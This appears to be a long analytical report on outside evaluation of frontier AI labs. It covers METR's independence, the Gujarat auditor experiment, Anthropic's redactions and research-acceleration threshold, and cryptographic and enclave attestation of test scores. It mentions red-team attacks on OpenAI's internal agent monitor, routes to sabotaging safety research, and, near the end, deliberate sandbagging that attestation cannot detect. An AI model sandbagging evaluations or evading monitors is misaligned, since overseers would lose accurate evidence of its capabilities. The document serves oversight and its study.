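OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, responded to Amodei's call for embedded evaluators by saying his company would do the same, 春夏冬 reports. OpenAI has since let one METR employee and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, spend three weeks attacking the system it uses to monitor its internal AI agents. They found several new vulnerabilities, as a METR employee had in a similar exercise at Anthropic in March. Irregular and AISI have also tested OpenAI's models. METR lists Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Amazon as companies that have piloted risk assessments with it. These companies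 have given METR access and free use of their models.

Evaluators who spend three weeks inside a monitoring system can find serious flaws, but that access doesn't let them observe the company deciding that a model is below a threshold. An evaluator embedded in the company might see the tests it dropped or the higher scores it never reported.

### Is METR independent enough?

Amodei compared embedded evaluators to the examiners regulators place inside large banks. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, answers that a bank examiner works for the government and can get people sent to prison, while METR stays only as long as Anthropic wants it there. METR has about 35 employees, while Anthropic has thousands. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of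 those employees. Gyges thinks the rules for financial auditors would disqualify many of METR's staff.

METR says it has never accepted funding from AI companies, and it can't take donations made by frontier AI companies' employees or at their direction. Gyges replies that free use of models is worth a lot of money. Gyges also traces a $10 million grant to a foundation whose main funders have invested in Anthropic, but concedes that the suspicion about this money can't be proved. The grant is weak evidence of influence. The point about permission is stronger, because it would hold even if no METR employee had ties to Anthropic and all of METR's funding came from a government.

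METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), the result of a pilot with several companies, says METR's work relies on strong working relationships with them and that this affected how it designed the process. For instance, METR offered participants a "silent exit option", apparently a way to withdraw without public notice. If companies with alarming results are more likely to use this option, the published report will make the industry look safer than it is. An evaluator that takes no money from developers can still be reluctant to lose the access it needs to do its job.

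### Paid auditors in Gujarat

The best experimental evidence on paying auditors comes from a study of factories in the Indian state of Gujarat, *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013). The state required many industrial plants to have their pollution audited, but each plant chose and paid its own auditor, so an auditor who reported a violation risked losing the client.

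Working with the state's regulator, the researchers randomly divided 473 plants into two groups and ran the experiment for two years. One group kept the old system. In the other, the researchers assigned auditors to plants at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central pool. Independent engineers also repeated the measurements at a random sample of plants, and in the second year auditors earned more if their readings had been accurate.

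Under the old system, auditors reported that 7 percent of plants broke the limit for particulates in the air, but repeat measurements showed that about 59 percent did. Many of the reported readings were just below the limit, where a false reading would satisfy both the client and the regulator. Under the new system, auditors were about 80 percent less likely to report falsely that a reading met the standard. The plants also reduced their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations on average, with most of the reduction at the dirtiest plants.

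The experiment is strong evidence that auditors' incentives can corrupt a measurement and that changing those incentives can help. It combined several changes, so it can't establish how much each one contributed. It also relied on a regulator that could punish or close a plant, which gave managers a reason to care about an accurate report.

AI developers could copy the central fund fairly easily. Random assignment is harder because there are so few competent evaluators. Suppose three organisations can run a certain test and one of them is lenient. A developer that chooses its own evaluator can pick the lenient one every time. A random draw would select it only a third of the time, but the developer might still get a lenient report on an important model. Rotating evaluators would also expose trade secrets to more people.

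The chance that repeat measurements catch a dishonest evaluator also depends on how many reports it falsifies. If a second team rechecks one evaluation in five and would expose a false result 90 percent of the time, each false report has an 18 percent chance of exposure. An auditor who falsified ten reports would have an 86 percent chance of being caught, but an evaluator who falsified two would have only a 33 percent chance. An AI evaluator may handle only a few major models a year, and a central fund could afford to recheck all of those evaluations.

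Even then, a second result would be harder to interpret than a second reading of a chimney's emissions. Two honest teams can get very different scores from the same model if one has better software. *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that Irene Solaiman, policy chief at Hugging Face, told a conference in October that inconsistent methods make results hard to compare and that repeating a test may require access to a model's weights. Rechecking could only serve as a deterrent if the first team handed over its prompts, tools and full records.

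### Trusting a verdict without the evidence

Anthropic argues that it can't publish everything relevant to its safety work, because some details could help malicious people and some, such as how it trains its models, could help competitors. It therefore shows the evidence to an evaluator, who publishes conclusions and as much of the reasoning as possible. This worked tolerably well in the 2025 pilot. Anthropic marked each cut in the public text, and METR judged the cuts reasonable and said which ones mattered to its conclusions.

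The limits became obvious in November 2026, when METR assessed how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. Anthropic could redact any non-public information, not just the predefined categories it had announced in October. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says the company removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could state its main conclusions freely, disclose that redactions had occurred and list the important evidence it couldn't discuss.

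METR added that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were very unsure how to read it. This makes the redactions more damaging than if they hid a simple fact, such as whether a model had passed a test, which one trusted person could check and report. When experts disagree about what the evidence means, other experts need to see it to find mistakes, and the redactions prevent that.

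Redactions can also change readers' impressions. For its October review, METR examined an unredacted version of Anthropic's August report, which included examples of worrying behaviour and of how the monitoring system had responded. According to 春夏冬, these examples convinced METR that two routes to sabotaging safety research were riskier, and the monitoring weaker, than the public information suggested. METR recommended publishing four of the redacted items. It still agreed that the overall risk was low, though mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause a catastrophe.

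A list of redactions may also be incomplete. In the pilot with several companies, METR mentioned only the redactions it considered relevant enough, which it calls a subjective judgement. Some interesting supporting details were removed without specific notice to the reader.

In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Ajeya Cotra (2026), giving her own views and not METR's, objects to relying on private judgement at all. She argues that companies don't yet make standardised claims about the risk of losing control of AI that an auditor could verify, and that there are no settled methods for measuring that risk. A financial auditor can apply accounting rules that others wrote and tested in public, but an AI evaluator has to develop the method while reaching the verdict. If the evidence stays secret, other researchers can't improve the method. Her argument is strongest for new and poorly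 understood risks, and weaker for instructions on making a weapon, where publishing the evidence could cause the harm that the test was meant to prevent.

### Proposed remedies

Paying evaluators from a pool funded by several developers, or by taxpayers, would stop their income from depending on one client. The pool would work best if someone other than the developers chose the evaluators, as the researchers did in Gujarat. If every contributor could veto an appointment, the evaluators chosen would tend to be people no company feared. Public funding carries a different risk, since a government that wants its AI companies to win a race may not welcome bad news about them. AISI has already helped to fund METR, so a rule that counted their reports as two independent opinions would overstate their independence. EconoTimes reports that Anthropic aims to propose by 15 December 2026 how governments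 could help, covering who pays embedded evaluators, what they can see and how they stay independent.

Common standards would settle what an evaluator must see and report. Anthropic acknowledges that none exist for embedded evaluators, so each developer negotiates its own terms. A standard could require a list of every test the developer ran, notice of every redaction, and disclosure of evaluators' financial and personal ties. If evaluators were licensed, a regulator could also bar any that hid a conflict of interest or a bad result. But strict licensing could shrink an already small field, especially if it excluded anyone who had worked for a developer, because many people with the right expertise have done so.

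Developers could also disclose redacted evidence confidentially to a government. PulseAugur's *METR proposes greater transparency in frontier AI model development and risks* reports that METR suggested something similar in 2025, with different information going to officials, outside researchers or trusted intermediaries. METR also acknowledged that disclosure rules might discourage developers from looking for risks. Requiring developers to run specified tests would reduce this effect.

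The British Parliament is now testing whether Anthropic will disclose information confidentially. In late November Liam Byrne, who chairs the House of Commons committee on business and science, asked Anthropic for METR's full assessment of the company's research. Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland refused on 4 December. In *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, White (2026) wrote that the missing information could speed up other developers, but accepted that withholding it "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work".

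Byrne replied the same day. In *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, Byrne (2026) argued that the risk to Anthropic's trade secrets was a reason not to publish the material, but didn't prevent the company from showing it to a committee in confidence. He asked for a copy by 11 December. If Anthropic agrees, the committee will need advisers who can interpret evidence that METR and Anthropic found ambiguous, and it won't be able to tell the public exactly what they saw.

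## Anthropic's research-acceleration threshold in 2026

METR wrote the assessment Byrne asked for while Anthropic was deciding whether it had crossed a threshold in its Responsible Scaling Policy. The threshold is the point at which AI has roughly doubled the pace of AI progress. Anthropic changed the definition twice between February and July 2026, said in August that it hadn't reached the threshold, and said in November that it had. Enough of the policy, the reviews and the company's filings is public for outsiders to trace the threshold from its wording to its consequences.

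### What counts as double

The threshold covers AI that could automate or greatly speed up the work of large top-tier research teams in fields where fast progress could threaten international security, such as weapons, energy, robotics and AI itself. For now Anthropic looks only at AI research, which it finds easier to assess and which could quickly lead to the other dangers. Under version 3.4 of the policy, in force since July, Anthropic treats the threshold as met if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI progress shows a "dramatic acceleration" that probably comes from automating research. Only the acceleration test came close to being met in 2026.

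To meet the threshold, Anthropic must "observe or expect" progress in AI's overall capabilities at double the rate it would expect without significant help from AI. The new rate must also be double the fastest rate Anthropic has seen without such help over at least three generations of models. It must be plausible that automation, rather than more staff or computing power, accounts for a substantial part of the doubling. The trend must also seem likely to lead to even greater acceleration if it continues.

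"Double" has a technical meaning here. In the policy's example, a developer uses three times as much computation in a year and makes its methods three times as efficient, for a 9-fold gain. Double the rate of progress means two such years in one, which is 9 × 9, or an 81-fold gain. The acceleration is therefore a ratio of logarithms:

acceleration = log(gain this year) / log(gain in a baseline year)

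An 18-fold gain sounds like double a 9-fold one, but by this formula the acceleration is only about 1.3.

AI could double the pace at which methods improve and still not meet the definition. Methods would become 9 times as efficient in a year, but if computation still grew threefold, the total gain would be 27-fold and the acceleration 1.5. To reach an 81-fold gain without faster growth in computation, methods would have to become 27 times as efficient, which is three times the usual pace of improvement. Anthropic likewise warns that doubling researchers' productivity does not necessarily double progress.

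### Two revisions before the August report

In March 2025, Anthropic first set a separate threshold for dramatic acceleration. In its February 2026 rewrite, Anthropic put the threshold at the point where a model "could compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year".

Readers pointed out that the threshold could mean doubling either the progress of AI or the productivity of researchers. In April, Anthropic specified that it meant progress. It called this a minor update that didn't significantly change the policy, although the policy's list of changes mentions "some substantive changes" to the threshold. If AI made researchers twice as productive and methods therefore improved twice as fast, the threshold would be met under the productivity reading, but progress in the policy's example would be only 1.5 times as fast.

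The July revision dealt with a harder case, in which progress would have slowed to half its former pace without AI, but AI tools restored it. AI would then have doubled the pace of progress relative to no AI, without any visible acceleration. Anthropic decided that this should not count as meeting the threshold. It wants the threshold to capture the start of dramatic recursive self-improvement, in which AI speeds up the development of better AI, and a steady pace gives little reason to expect that. The company also conceded that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

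That explanation is sensible, but the baseline changed as well. The February text fixed it at 2018 to 2024, while the July text uses the fastest extended period without significant help from AI, whenever it occurred. Progress sped up in 2025, and in August Anthropic was fairly confident that this had come mainly from factors other than AI. Suppose an index of capability rose by 10 points a year from 2018 to 2024, by 15 in a faster period that lasted three model generations, and by 28 now. The present pace is 2.8 times the earlier baseline but only 1.87 times the later one, so the choice of baseline can decide the result. This doesn't prove that the February wording would have taken effect sooner, because that wording depended on what a model could do, and some of the increase in the example has other causes.

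The July version took effect on the 8th, a week before the cut-off date for the models covered by the August risk report. Anthropic therefore already had most of the data it would judge under the final wording when it settled that wording. It published the change and its reasons, and there is no public evidence that it had the coming result in mind.

### A conclusion that METR accepted on other evidence

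In its February risk report, Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6, or any less capable Anthropic model, automating research. Its evidence included an internal survey about how staff used the model. In a review published in May, METR agreed that the risk was very low but found the report's evidence inadequate to show this. METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion if it had seen only that evidence. It agreed because of evidence that appeared after the model's release, including its own tests and the absence of public reports that the model had automated any important field of research.

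METR thought the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk because the sample was small, the answer options were coarse, and the questions were poorly framed. METR's earlier research had also shown how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such surveys. METR also found that Anthropic had mistakenly counted one missing response as a "no".

The miscount was the easiest error to prove but probably not the most serious. If a company surveys ten researchers and none says the model could do their job, up to about 26 percent of all its researchers could still believe it could, at 95 percent confidence. If one of the ten never answered, the figure rises to about 28 percent. A larger sample would help far more than a corrected count, but neither would show whether the researchers were right about the model.

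METR's more important objection was to the argument itself. Anthropic had focused on whether AI could fully automate research and overlooked the possibility that AI might substantially speed up research long before then. METR recommended reporting evidence that would give earlier warning. It also wrote an updated review to match corrections it expected Anthropic to make, but advised readers to consult the original review, which covered the report METR had received.

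### "Less than a factor of 2"

By August, Anthropic was reporting leading indicators, which are measurements that change before the capabilities of finished models do. According to SiliconANGLE, the company said it had not met the threshold but was less confident of this than before. Zinner notes that Anthropic put the acceleration at "less than a factor of 2" in its public report.

METR read a private version that was less reassuring. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic's central estimate in that version was just under 2. The company thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but said an overall figure above 2 seemed plausible. METR calculated that the figures for one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97, which in the policy's example would mean a 76-fold yearly gain instead of an 81-fold one. METR suggested that "roughly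 two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

The public statement was accurate, since 1.97 is less than 2. But a reader who saw only "less than a factor of 2" could reasonably have assumed 1.3 or 1.5, and would not have known that Anthropic's own staff thought the threshold might already have been crossed. An outside evaluator discovered the difference only because it could see both versions.

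METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its models as of 15 July was low. It also concluded that those models had plausibly already crossed the threshold, which METR calls an early warning threshold. Zinner adds that most of the relevant researchers at both METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking the models had not crossed it.

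In August, the people who knew most thought the threshold probably hadn't been crossed, but might have been. The policy doesn't specify how sure Anthropic has to be. If Anthropic had to act on unresolved doubt, as OpenAI did with Astra and as Anthropic's own 2025 policy required, the duties would have taken effect in August, because the estimate was just under 2 and the true value could plausibly have been higher than 2.

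### How fast Anthropic was improving

METR published its wider assessment on the same day as the review. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) describes the work behind the assessment. A small team spent 11 weeks, from August to October, examining internal performance data for released and unreleased models, along with figures on training compute, staffing and employees' survey answers. It also interviewed about 15 employees. Most of the METR staff involved judged that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025. Much of the evidence for this judgement is redacted from the public version.

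AP (2026) reported that Anthropic was developing its AI systems about twice as fast as a year earlier. AP omitted the finding's restriction to well-specified tasks, which matters because it is unclear how far the finding applies to more complicated work.

The public part of the case relies mainly on a version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. The acceleration is the slope of the recent trend divided by the slope of the earlier one. A single model's score can change this ratio a lot. Suppose the index used to rise by 15 points a year and rose by 29 in the past year, an acceleration of 1.93. If the newest model's score were 4 points too high, the true acceleration would be 1.67. If the score were 2 points too low, it would be 2.07, and Anthropic would be over the threshold.

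Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, gives an estimate of about 1.9 from the index when it includes Anthropic's latest internal models. He reports an interval of roughly 1.3 to 3 around METR's headline figure of two. Lorica reports that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when the data include other companies' models. The last column of the table shows each figure in terms of the policy's example.

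| Basis of the estimate | Acceleration | Yearly gain if the baseline is 9-fold |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest of METR's alternative analyses | 1.1 | 11-fold |
| Other companies' models included | 1.4 | 22-fold |
| Anthropic's latest internal models included | About 1.9 | 65-fold |
| The policy's threshold | 2 | 81-fold |
| Highest of METR's alternative analyses | 2.9 | 585-fold |

With this much uncertainty, the gap between 1.97 and 2 means very little. If the range from 1.3 to 3 is a 95 percent interval, and the uncertainty about the August figure was similar, there was a 47 percent chance that the true acceleration exceeded 2. Anthropic believed its estimate was probably too high, which would lower that chance somewhat. No realistic amount of extra data would have let anybody say in August whether the true acceleration was above or below 2.

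The policy's threshold also refers to progress in AI's aggregate capabilities without specifying whose AI. The figure of 1.4, which is well short of double, applies if the threshold means the pace of the whole frontier, but 1.9 is more relevant if it means Anthropic's own pace. Anthropic's reason for the threshold is that AI might start to improve itself rapidly. This suggests measuring its own pace, since such a change could happen inside one company while its competitors carried on as before. But a company that had merely been catching up with its rivals would also look faster when measured alone.

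METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration. It tentatively attributed about 80 percent of the current acceleration to help from AI, though other factors probably mattered more in late 2025. If progress is now twice as fast as before, the rate without AI would be 1.2 times the old rate, and the present rate would be only 1.67 times that. Read strictly, the policy requires double the rate that Anthropic would expect without AI, so this result would fall short. But the policy separately requires only that automation plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling, which would add little if AI had to supply all of it. Anthropic therefore probably meant double the rate expected from the earlier trend. The wording is consistent with both interpretations, and they give opposite answers with METR's numbers.

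The condition about further acceleration is the hardest for outsiders to check. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop progress from accelerating further over the next year, but Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic redacted the analysis of possible bottlenecks. Zinner reports that Anthropic also redacted forecasts for future models. The analysis and the forecasts both bear directly on whether the acceleration will continue.

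Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, concluded from the public assessment and the policy that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold, and she did not think the question was close. She took no part in METR's project and had not seen the unredacted text. Her reading is reasonable if the relevant pace is Anthropic's own and METR's period is the right baseline. Someone who rejected either assumption could accept all of METR's measurements and still disagree with her.

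### Three versions of a securities filing

Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public during these weeks and had to describe the risks to investors. In the original filing, on 26 October, it warned that it might not identify a significant acceleration in its development until after it had occurred. On 2 November it added that this had happened before. In the November version, Anthropic also said that it "may imminently meet" the threshold.

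METR published its findings three days later. On 9 November Anthropic released the system card, a technical report, for Claude Mythos 5.2. In it, Anthropic said it did not consider the model to have met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". The next day it filed another version of the prospectus, in which it said it had determined that the threshold was met, "based on what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress". It also removed a sentence saying that it had not designated any current model as exceeding the threshold.

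The system card and the filing are compatible because the policy lets Anthropic act on an expected doubling. This is an advantage because, as Anthropic told investors, much of its evidence comes from lagging indicators. By the time a finished model shows that progress has sped up, the research that produced the model is already over. Almost 17 weeks passed between 15 July, when METR thinks the models may have crossed the threshold, and 10 November. At double the usual pace, that is enough time for about eight months of ordinary progress.

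But an expectation is harder to check than a measurement. METR could examine the August figures and point out that they implied 1.97. Anthropic has not said which future models it had in mind on 10 November, how much acceleration it expects from them, or when. Anthropic's forecasts are redacted, so the public can't compare them with what happens later.

Anthropic had a reason to be candid in its share prospectus, because US law lets investors sue over material misstatements and omissions in one. Two days after the determination, Zinner could find no separate announcement of it in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page. The filing doesn't show whether legal exposure affected the timing, but a company has less to gain from waiting if it faces penalties for leaving something out.

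### What the determination required

Once the threshold is met, the policy commits Anthropic to five kinds of work.

- It must complete ambitious research projects on protecting its systems from the best-resourced attackers.
- It must keep logs of all critical AI development and use AI to search them for security threats and for worrying behaviour by people or AI systems.
- It must assess its models' behaviour systematically, including by examining their internal workings.
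- It must get better at finding jailbreaks than all the participants in its established bug bounty programmes combined.
- It must publish risk reports on all of this, with review by at least one outside expert body.

This would be useful work, but some of it was already under way. Anthropic announced in April that it had launched the planned security research projects. According to Williams and Freund, the commitment at this threshold is to pursue goals in the company's safety roadmap, which Anthropic can change. The policy sets no deadline counted from the date of the determination. Anthropic told investors that it was still "evaluating the implications".

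None of the five duties is a pause, so they do not include the halt in general releases that Anthropic announced in November. The policy's recommendations for the industry at this level are much more demanding. Anthropic thinks a developer should make a strong argument that its models would not make even users backed by the most powerful states significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe, and that nobody inside the company, including the chief executive, could misuse the models to cause one. Anthropic does not promise to meet that standard alone. It also has two duties to delay that depend on its competitors, and it has not said publicly whether either now applies.

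The decision to rely on expected models also leaves a gap, because several other provisions apply only to a "highly capable" model, meaning one over this threshold. Anthropic has concluded that the threshold is met, but it has not named a model that crossed it, and it says that Mythos 5.2 did not. The duty to delay when in the lead could still apply, because it covers models that Anthropic will "imminently develop". The rule requiring a full outside review of a heavily redacted risk report applies only if the report covers a highly capable model, so Anthropic could argue that no existing model triggers it. The separate duty to publish reviewed reports at this threshold would remain.

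### Who detected the crossing

There is a good case that this trigger worked. In May, METR told Anthropic that it was focusing too narrowly on full automation and needed evidence that would give earlier warning. By August, Anthropic was reporting leading indicators of acceleration. METR then compared the public and private versions, published the 1.97 figure and said that the July models might already have crossed the threshold. Five days later, Anthropic declared that it had been met, without waiting for proof from a finished model.

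It is unclear from the order of events whether METR changed Anthropic's mind. Anthropic told investors on 2 November, before METR published anything, that it might soon meet the threshold. By then, however, Anthropic had probably seen a draft from METR so that it could make redactions. METR's clearest contribution was correcting what the public had been told about August.

METR's role also depended on Anthropic's cooperation. The policy didn't require an outside review of the August report, because Anthropic had not concluded that any model in the report was highly capable. Since April, the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects most of its board, has been able to request such a review, but Mowshowitz noted that it had not done so for this report. METR examined the figures under terms it had negotiated with Anthropic. If Anthropic had declined to share them, the policy would still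 have allowed it to publish "less than a factor of 2" when no outsider could see how much less.

A critic can also point out that Anthropic, the party with the most at stake, wrote the definition, revised it shortly before applying it, held the data, decided which evidence the public could see and chose the date of the declaration. The revisions had reasonable explanations, and Anthropic did not take the simplest way to protect its interests, which was to keep saying that no current model had crossed the threshold. But METR could only publish its opinion, not declare the threshold met, and its researchers mostly leaned toward the opposite conclusion about July.

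Anthropic probably found it easier to be open because the declaration had few consequences for it. Under the policy it replaced in February, a crossing could have forced the long pause that Karnofsky feared. That policy would have left Anthropic to settle all the disputed points (the baseline, whose progress counts, and how likely a crossing has to be), each of which could have been worth months of its revenue.

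## What cryptographic and hardware proof can show about an evaluation

METR could calculate its figure of 1.97 only because Anthropic gave it the data, and the public has to trust METR's calculation. Cryptography and secure hardware can replace some of this trust with attestation, which is evidence that a computer ran a particular computation on a particular model and data. Attestation suits tests that a computer can run and grade by itself. It could cover the 100 laboratory questions in the invented contract with the cloud company, but not a judgement like METR's about the pace of research.

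### Fixing the model and the test in advance

A cryptographic hash function turns a file of any size into a short string that serves as its fingerprint. Changing a single number in a model's weights changes the fingerprint completely, and nobody has a practical way to make two different files with the same fingerprint. A developer can therefore commit to a set of weights without revealing them by publishing their fingerprint before a test. Anyone who later computes the fingerprint of the tested file and compares it with the published one would notice a substitution.

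An evaluator can commit to a secret test in the same way, with one precaution. Suppose the evaluator publishes the fingerprint of an answer key for ten yes-or-no questions. There are only 1,024 possible keys, so the developer could compute all their fingerprints and see which one matches. To prevent this, the evaluator adds a long random number r to the file and publishes

c = H(test, r)

where H is the hash function. If the evaluator later reveals the test and r, everybody can recompute c and confirm that the questions didn't change.

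If a developer commits to its model's weights before seeing the questions, it can't train that model on them. Committing to the questions before seeing the answers likewise prevents an evaluator from secretly dropping those the model got right. The evaluator's commitment should also cover the prompts, tools, number of attempts and grading program, since each affects the score.

Commitments don't prevent lying about the result. A developer could still report 48 when the committed model had scored 71 on the committed test.

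### Proving a score without showing the model

A zero-knowledge proof shows that a calculation on secret data gave a stated result, without revealing the data. This is possible because checking a calculation can take much less work than doing it, provided the checker makes random choices that the other side can't predict.

Most of the work in running a language model consists of multiplying large grids of numbers, called matrices. Suppose a developer claims that A × B = C. The checker picks a random column of numbers, r, and tests whether

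A × (B × r) = C × r

If matrix A has the rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and B has the rows (5, 6) and (7, 8), their product has the rows (19, 22) and (43, 50). Suppose the developer claims that the last number is 51. To check the claim with the vector r = (3, 7), a verifier multiplies r by B and then multiplies the result by A, which gives (211, 479). Multiplying r by the claimed product gives (211, 486) instead, which exposes the error. For large matrices, this check takes far fewer steps than repeating the full multiplication.

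Zero-knowledge systems run more elaborate checks of this kind on committed values, so the checker learns that the equations hold but not which numbers are in them. Many systems derive the random choices from a hash of the developer's commitments, so the developer can produce the proof alone and anyone can check it later.

*Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs* (South, Camuto and colleagues, 2024) applies such proofs to AI evaluations. The developer publishes the fingerprint of its weights and proves, for each test question, that a model with that fingerprint gave the stated answer. A further proof can combine the answers and reveal only the total score. Proving a single output token from a language model with 250,000 parameters, tiny by commercial standards, took 2,781 seconds and required a 219-gigabyte file, although checking the proof took less than three seconds.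 At that speed, proving the results of a test with 100 one-token answers would have taken more than three days.

Developers can also prove facts about training. *Trustless Audits without Revealing Data or Models* (Waiwitlikhit, Stoica and colleagues, 2024) describes ZkAudit, a system in which the developer commits to its training data and proves that the model's weights came from training on that data. The developer can then prove that its answers to auditors' questions about the data or the model are correct. Checking whether a small recommendation system was suppressing an item cost about $10, and an audit that required training the system twice cost $8,456.

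Another ZkAudit test checked whether 1,020 training images resembled a copyright holder's work, and cost $108. A similar check could show whether test questions had leaked into a model's training data, as forty did in the invented contract. But at roughly ten cents an item, checking a billion documents would cost about $100 million. ZkAudit also reveals the model's architecture, which Anthropic withholds even from METR's embedded staff.

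### How large a model can be proved

In April 2026, *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* called zero-knowledge proofs computationally prohibitive for models with tens of billions of parameters. By November, Solberg (2026), in *Sable*, had proved the output of Qwen2.5-32B, an open model with 32 billion parameters. Proving 4,096 tokens took 92.5 seconds on one graphics processor and cost about 6.4 cents. But Sable's proofs are not zero-knowledge. Solberg estimates that a closed model's weights would leak after about 20,000 proofs, so the present system suits models whose weights are already public.

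Proofs made with Anthropic's FlashProve hide the model's weights. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) suggests that such proofs could help verify compliance with rules on the pace of AI development. Solberg reports that FlashProve works on Llama 4 Maverick, an open model with 400.7 billion parameters that uses about 16 billion of them for each token. On one Nvidia H100 processor, FlashProve handles about 111 tokens a second in windows of 1,024 tokens. At that speed, a test of 100 short questions with one-token answers would take less than 20 minutes. Song (2026), in *FlashProve-Next*, says that proving takes 71 to 93 times as long as an efficient server needs just to read the same text.

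Llama 4 Maverick appears to be the largest model for which anyone has published a proving speed. The leading companies don't disclose the sizes of their best models, so outsiders can't say how much larger those are. DeepSeek-V3, an open model from 2024, already had 671 billion parameters. *Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Inference of Models* (2025) describes a framework that can support DeepSeek-V3, but a description is weaker evidence than a timed proof.

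The length of a test is probably a greater obstacle than the size of the model. AISI let models use up to 100 million tokens in its simulated network attack. At Sable's price, proving that many tokens would cost only about $1,600. But an agent attacking a network has to refer back to much more text than fits in FlashProve's 1,024-token windows or the 16,384 tokens Sable has managed. The proof would also have to cover the simulated network and the grading program, because a record of what the model wrote doesn't show how the network responded. South and colleagues foresaw a similar difficulty with programming tests, where a fully private proof must cover both writing the code and running it.

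The model covered by the proof may also differ slightly from the one a company normally runs. Companies run models with rounded decimal arithmetic, which can give different results on different machines. Sable and FlashProve need exact results, so they convert the model to whole-number arithmetic. Sable's version of Qwen2.5-32B picks the same most likely next token as the original 86.3 percent of the time. The converted versions of two newer models scored within 1.6 percentage points of the originals on a test of general knowledge. Even that small difference could lower a score from 61 to 59.4 and keep a model below a trigger set at 60.

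### Running the test in sealed hardware

Town Crier fetched data from websites inside an enclave, a sealed part of a processor also known as a trusted execution environment. An enclave can sign a statement of what it ran and keep its contents secret from the machine's owner, so it could run a secret test on a secret model. Enclaves run ordinary software, so in principle they can run tests that give an agent tools and a simulated network, as well as tests that consist of a list of questions.

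In *Attestable Audits*, Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025) built a prototype for running AI evaluations in Amazon's enclaves. They gave Llama-3.1-8B, a model with 8 billion parameters, 500 prompts from each of three standard benchmarks. The enclave had no graphics processor, so the model produced 1.84 tokens a second instead of 202. Generating 100,000 tokens cost $5.80 instead of $0.12, about 48 times as much. Schnabl and colleagues expect that enclaves with graphics processors could reduce the overhead to about five times.

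The model was compressed to save memory and scored 51.4 percent on a knowledge test. The uncompressed model scored 58.9 percent on a graphics processor, partly because it could also take in more text at once. If a safety rule had set its trigger at 55 percent, the enclave would have signed an accurate score below the trigger, even though the uncompressed model scored above it.

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) lists safety evaluations among the things enclaves could attest to. It also says that enclaves on AI chips need more research and development before governments could use them to enforce rules.

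### A signed score from start to finish

A version of Schnabl and colleagues' protocol could supply the score for the hypothetical contract. The developer wants the cloud company to open public access, which the contract allows only if the model scores below 60.

1. The developer publishes the fingerprint of its model's weights.
2. The evaluator publishes a commitment to the 100 questions, the answers, the prompts and tools, the number of attempts and the trigger of 60.
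3. The contract issues a one-time number for the run.
4. The enclave starts from published software, creates an encryption key and signs a statement identifying both. The developer and the evaluator check that the software is the version they agreed on and that the signature traces back to the enclave's manufacturer.
5. Each of them encrypts its files so that only the enclave can open them. The enclave computes the fingerprints and stops if either differs from the published one.
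6. The enclave runs and grades the test. It signs a statement containing both fingerprints, the run number and either "below 60" or "60 or more", and then erases the files.
7. The contract checks the signature, the fingerprints and the run number. It opens access if the statement reads "below 60" and otherwise keeps it blocked.

The evaluator never sees the weights, the developer never sees the questions, and the cloud company sees neither. The run number stops the developer from repeating the test and submitting only the lowest result. The developer could still switch off the machine during a run and ask for another attempt, so the contract should treat a missing result as "60 or more".

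### What the signature leaves unproved

| Claim | Does the signed result establish it? |
|---|---|
| The committed model took the committed test | Yes, if the enclave is secure |
| The agreed program graded the answers | Yes, if the enclave is secure |
| Nobody altered the result or chose it from several | Yes, if the contract also accounts for every run number |
| The test measures the danger | No. The enclave runs whatever questions the evaluator supplies |
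| The elicitation was adequate | No. The enclave uses only the prompts, tools and attempts in the commitment |
| The model did not sandbag | No. A deliberately wrong answer counts the same as an honest mistake |
| The tested model is the one in use | No. The statement covers a single run |

South and colleagues write that an attestation is "only as useful as the evaluation itself". They warn that a developer could train a model to do well on the chosen tests and then serve that same model. A developer trying to avoid a safety trigger would instead train the model to do badly.

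Secrecy can make some of the remaining gaps worse, because outsiders can't judge the quality of questions they haven't seen. The evaluator could show the questions to a regulator in confidence, or publish them after retiring the test, and the cryptographic commitment would prove that these were the questions the model had answered. Questions that could help someone make a weapon would have to stay secret even after the test was retired.

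Fixing the prompts in advance also stops the evaluator from improving them when the model fails. Such improvements often reveal that a model can do more than it first appeared to. METR avoids part of this problem by trying out its software on practice tasks before the main test. An evaluator using an enclave could similarly refine its prompts on a separate set of questions before committing to them.

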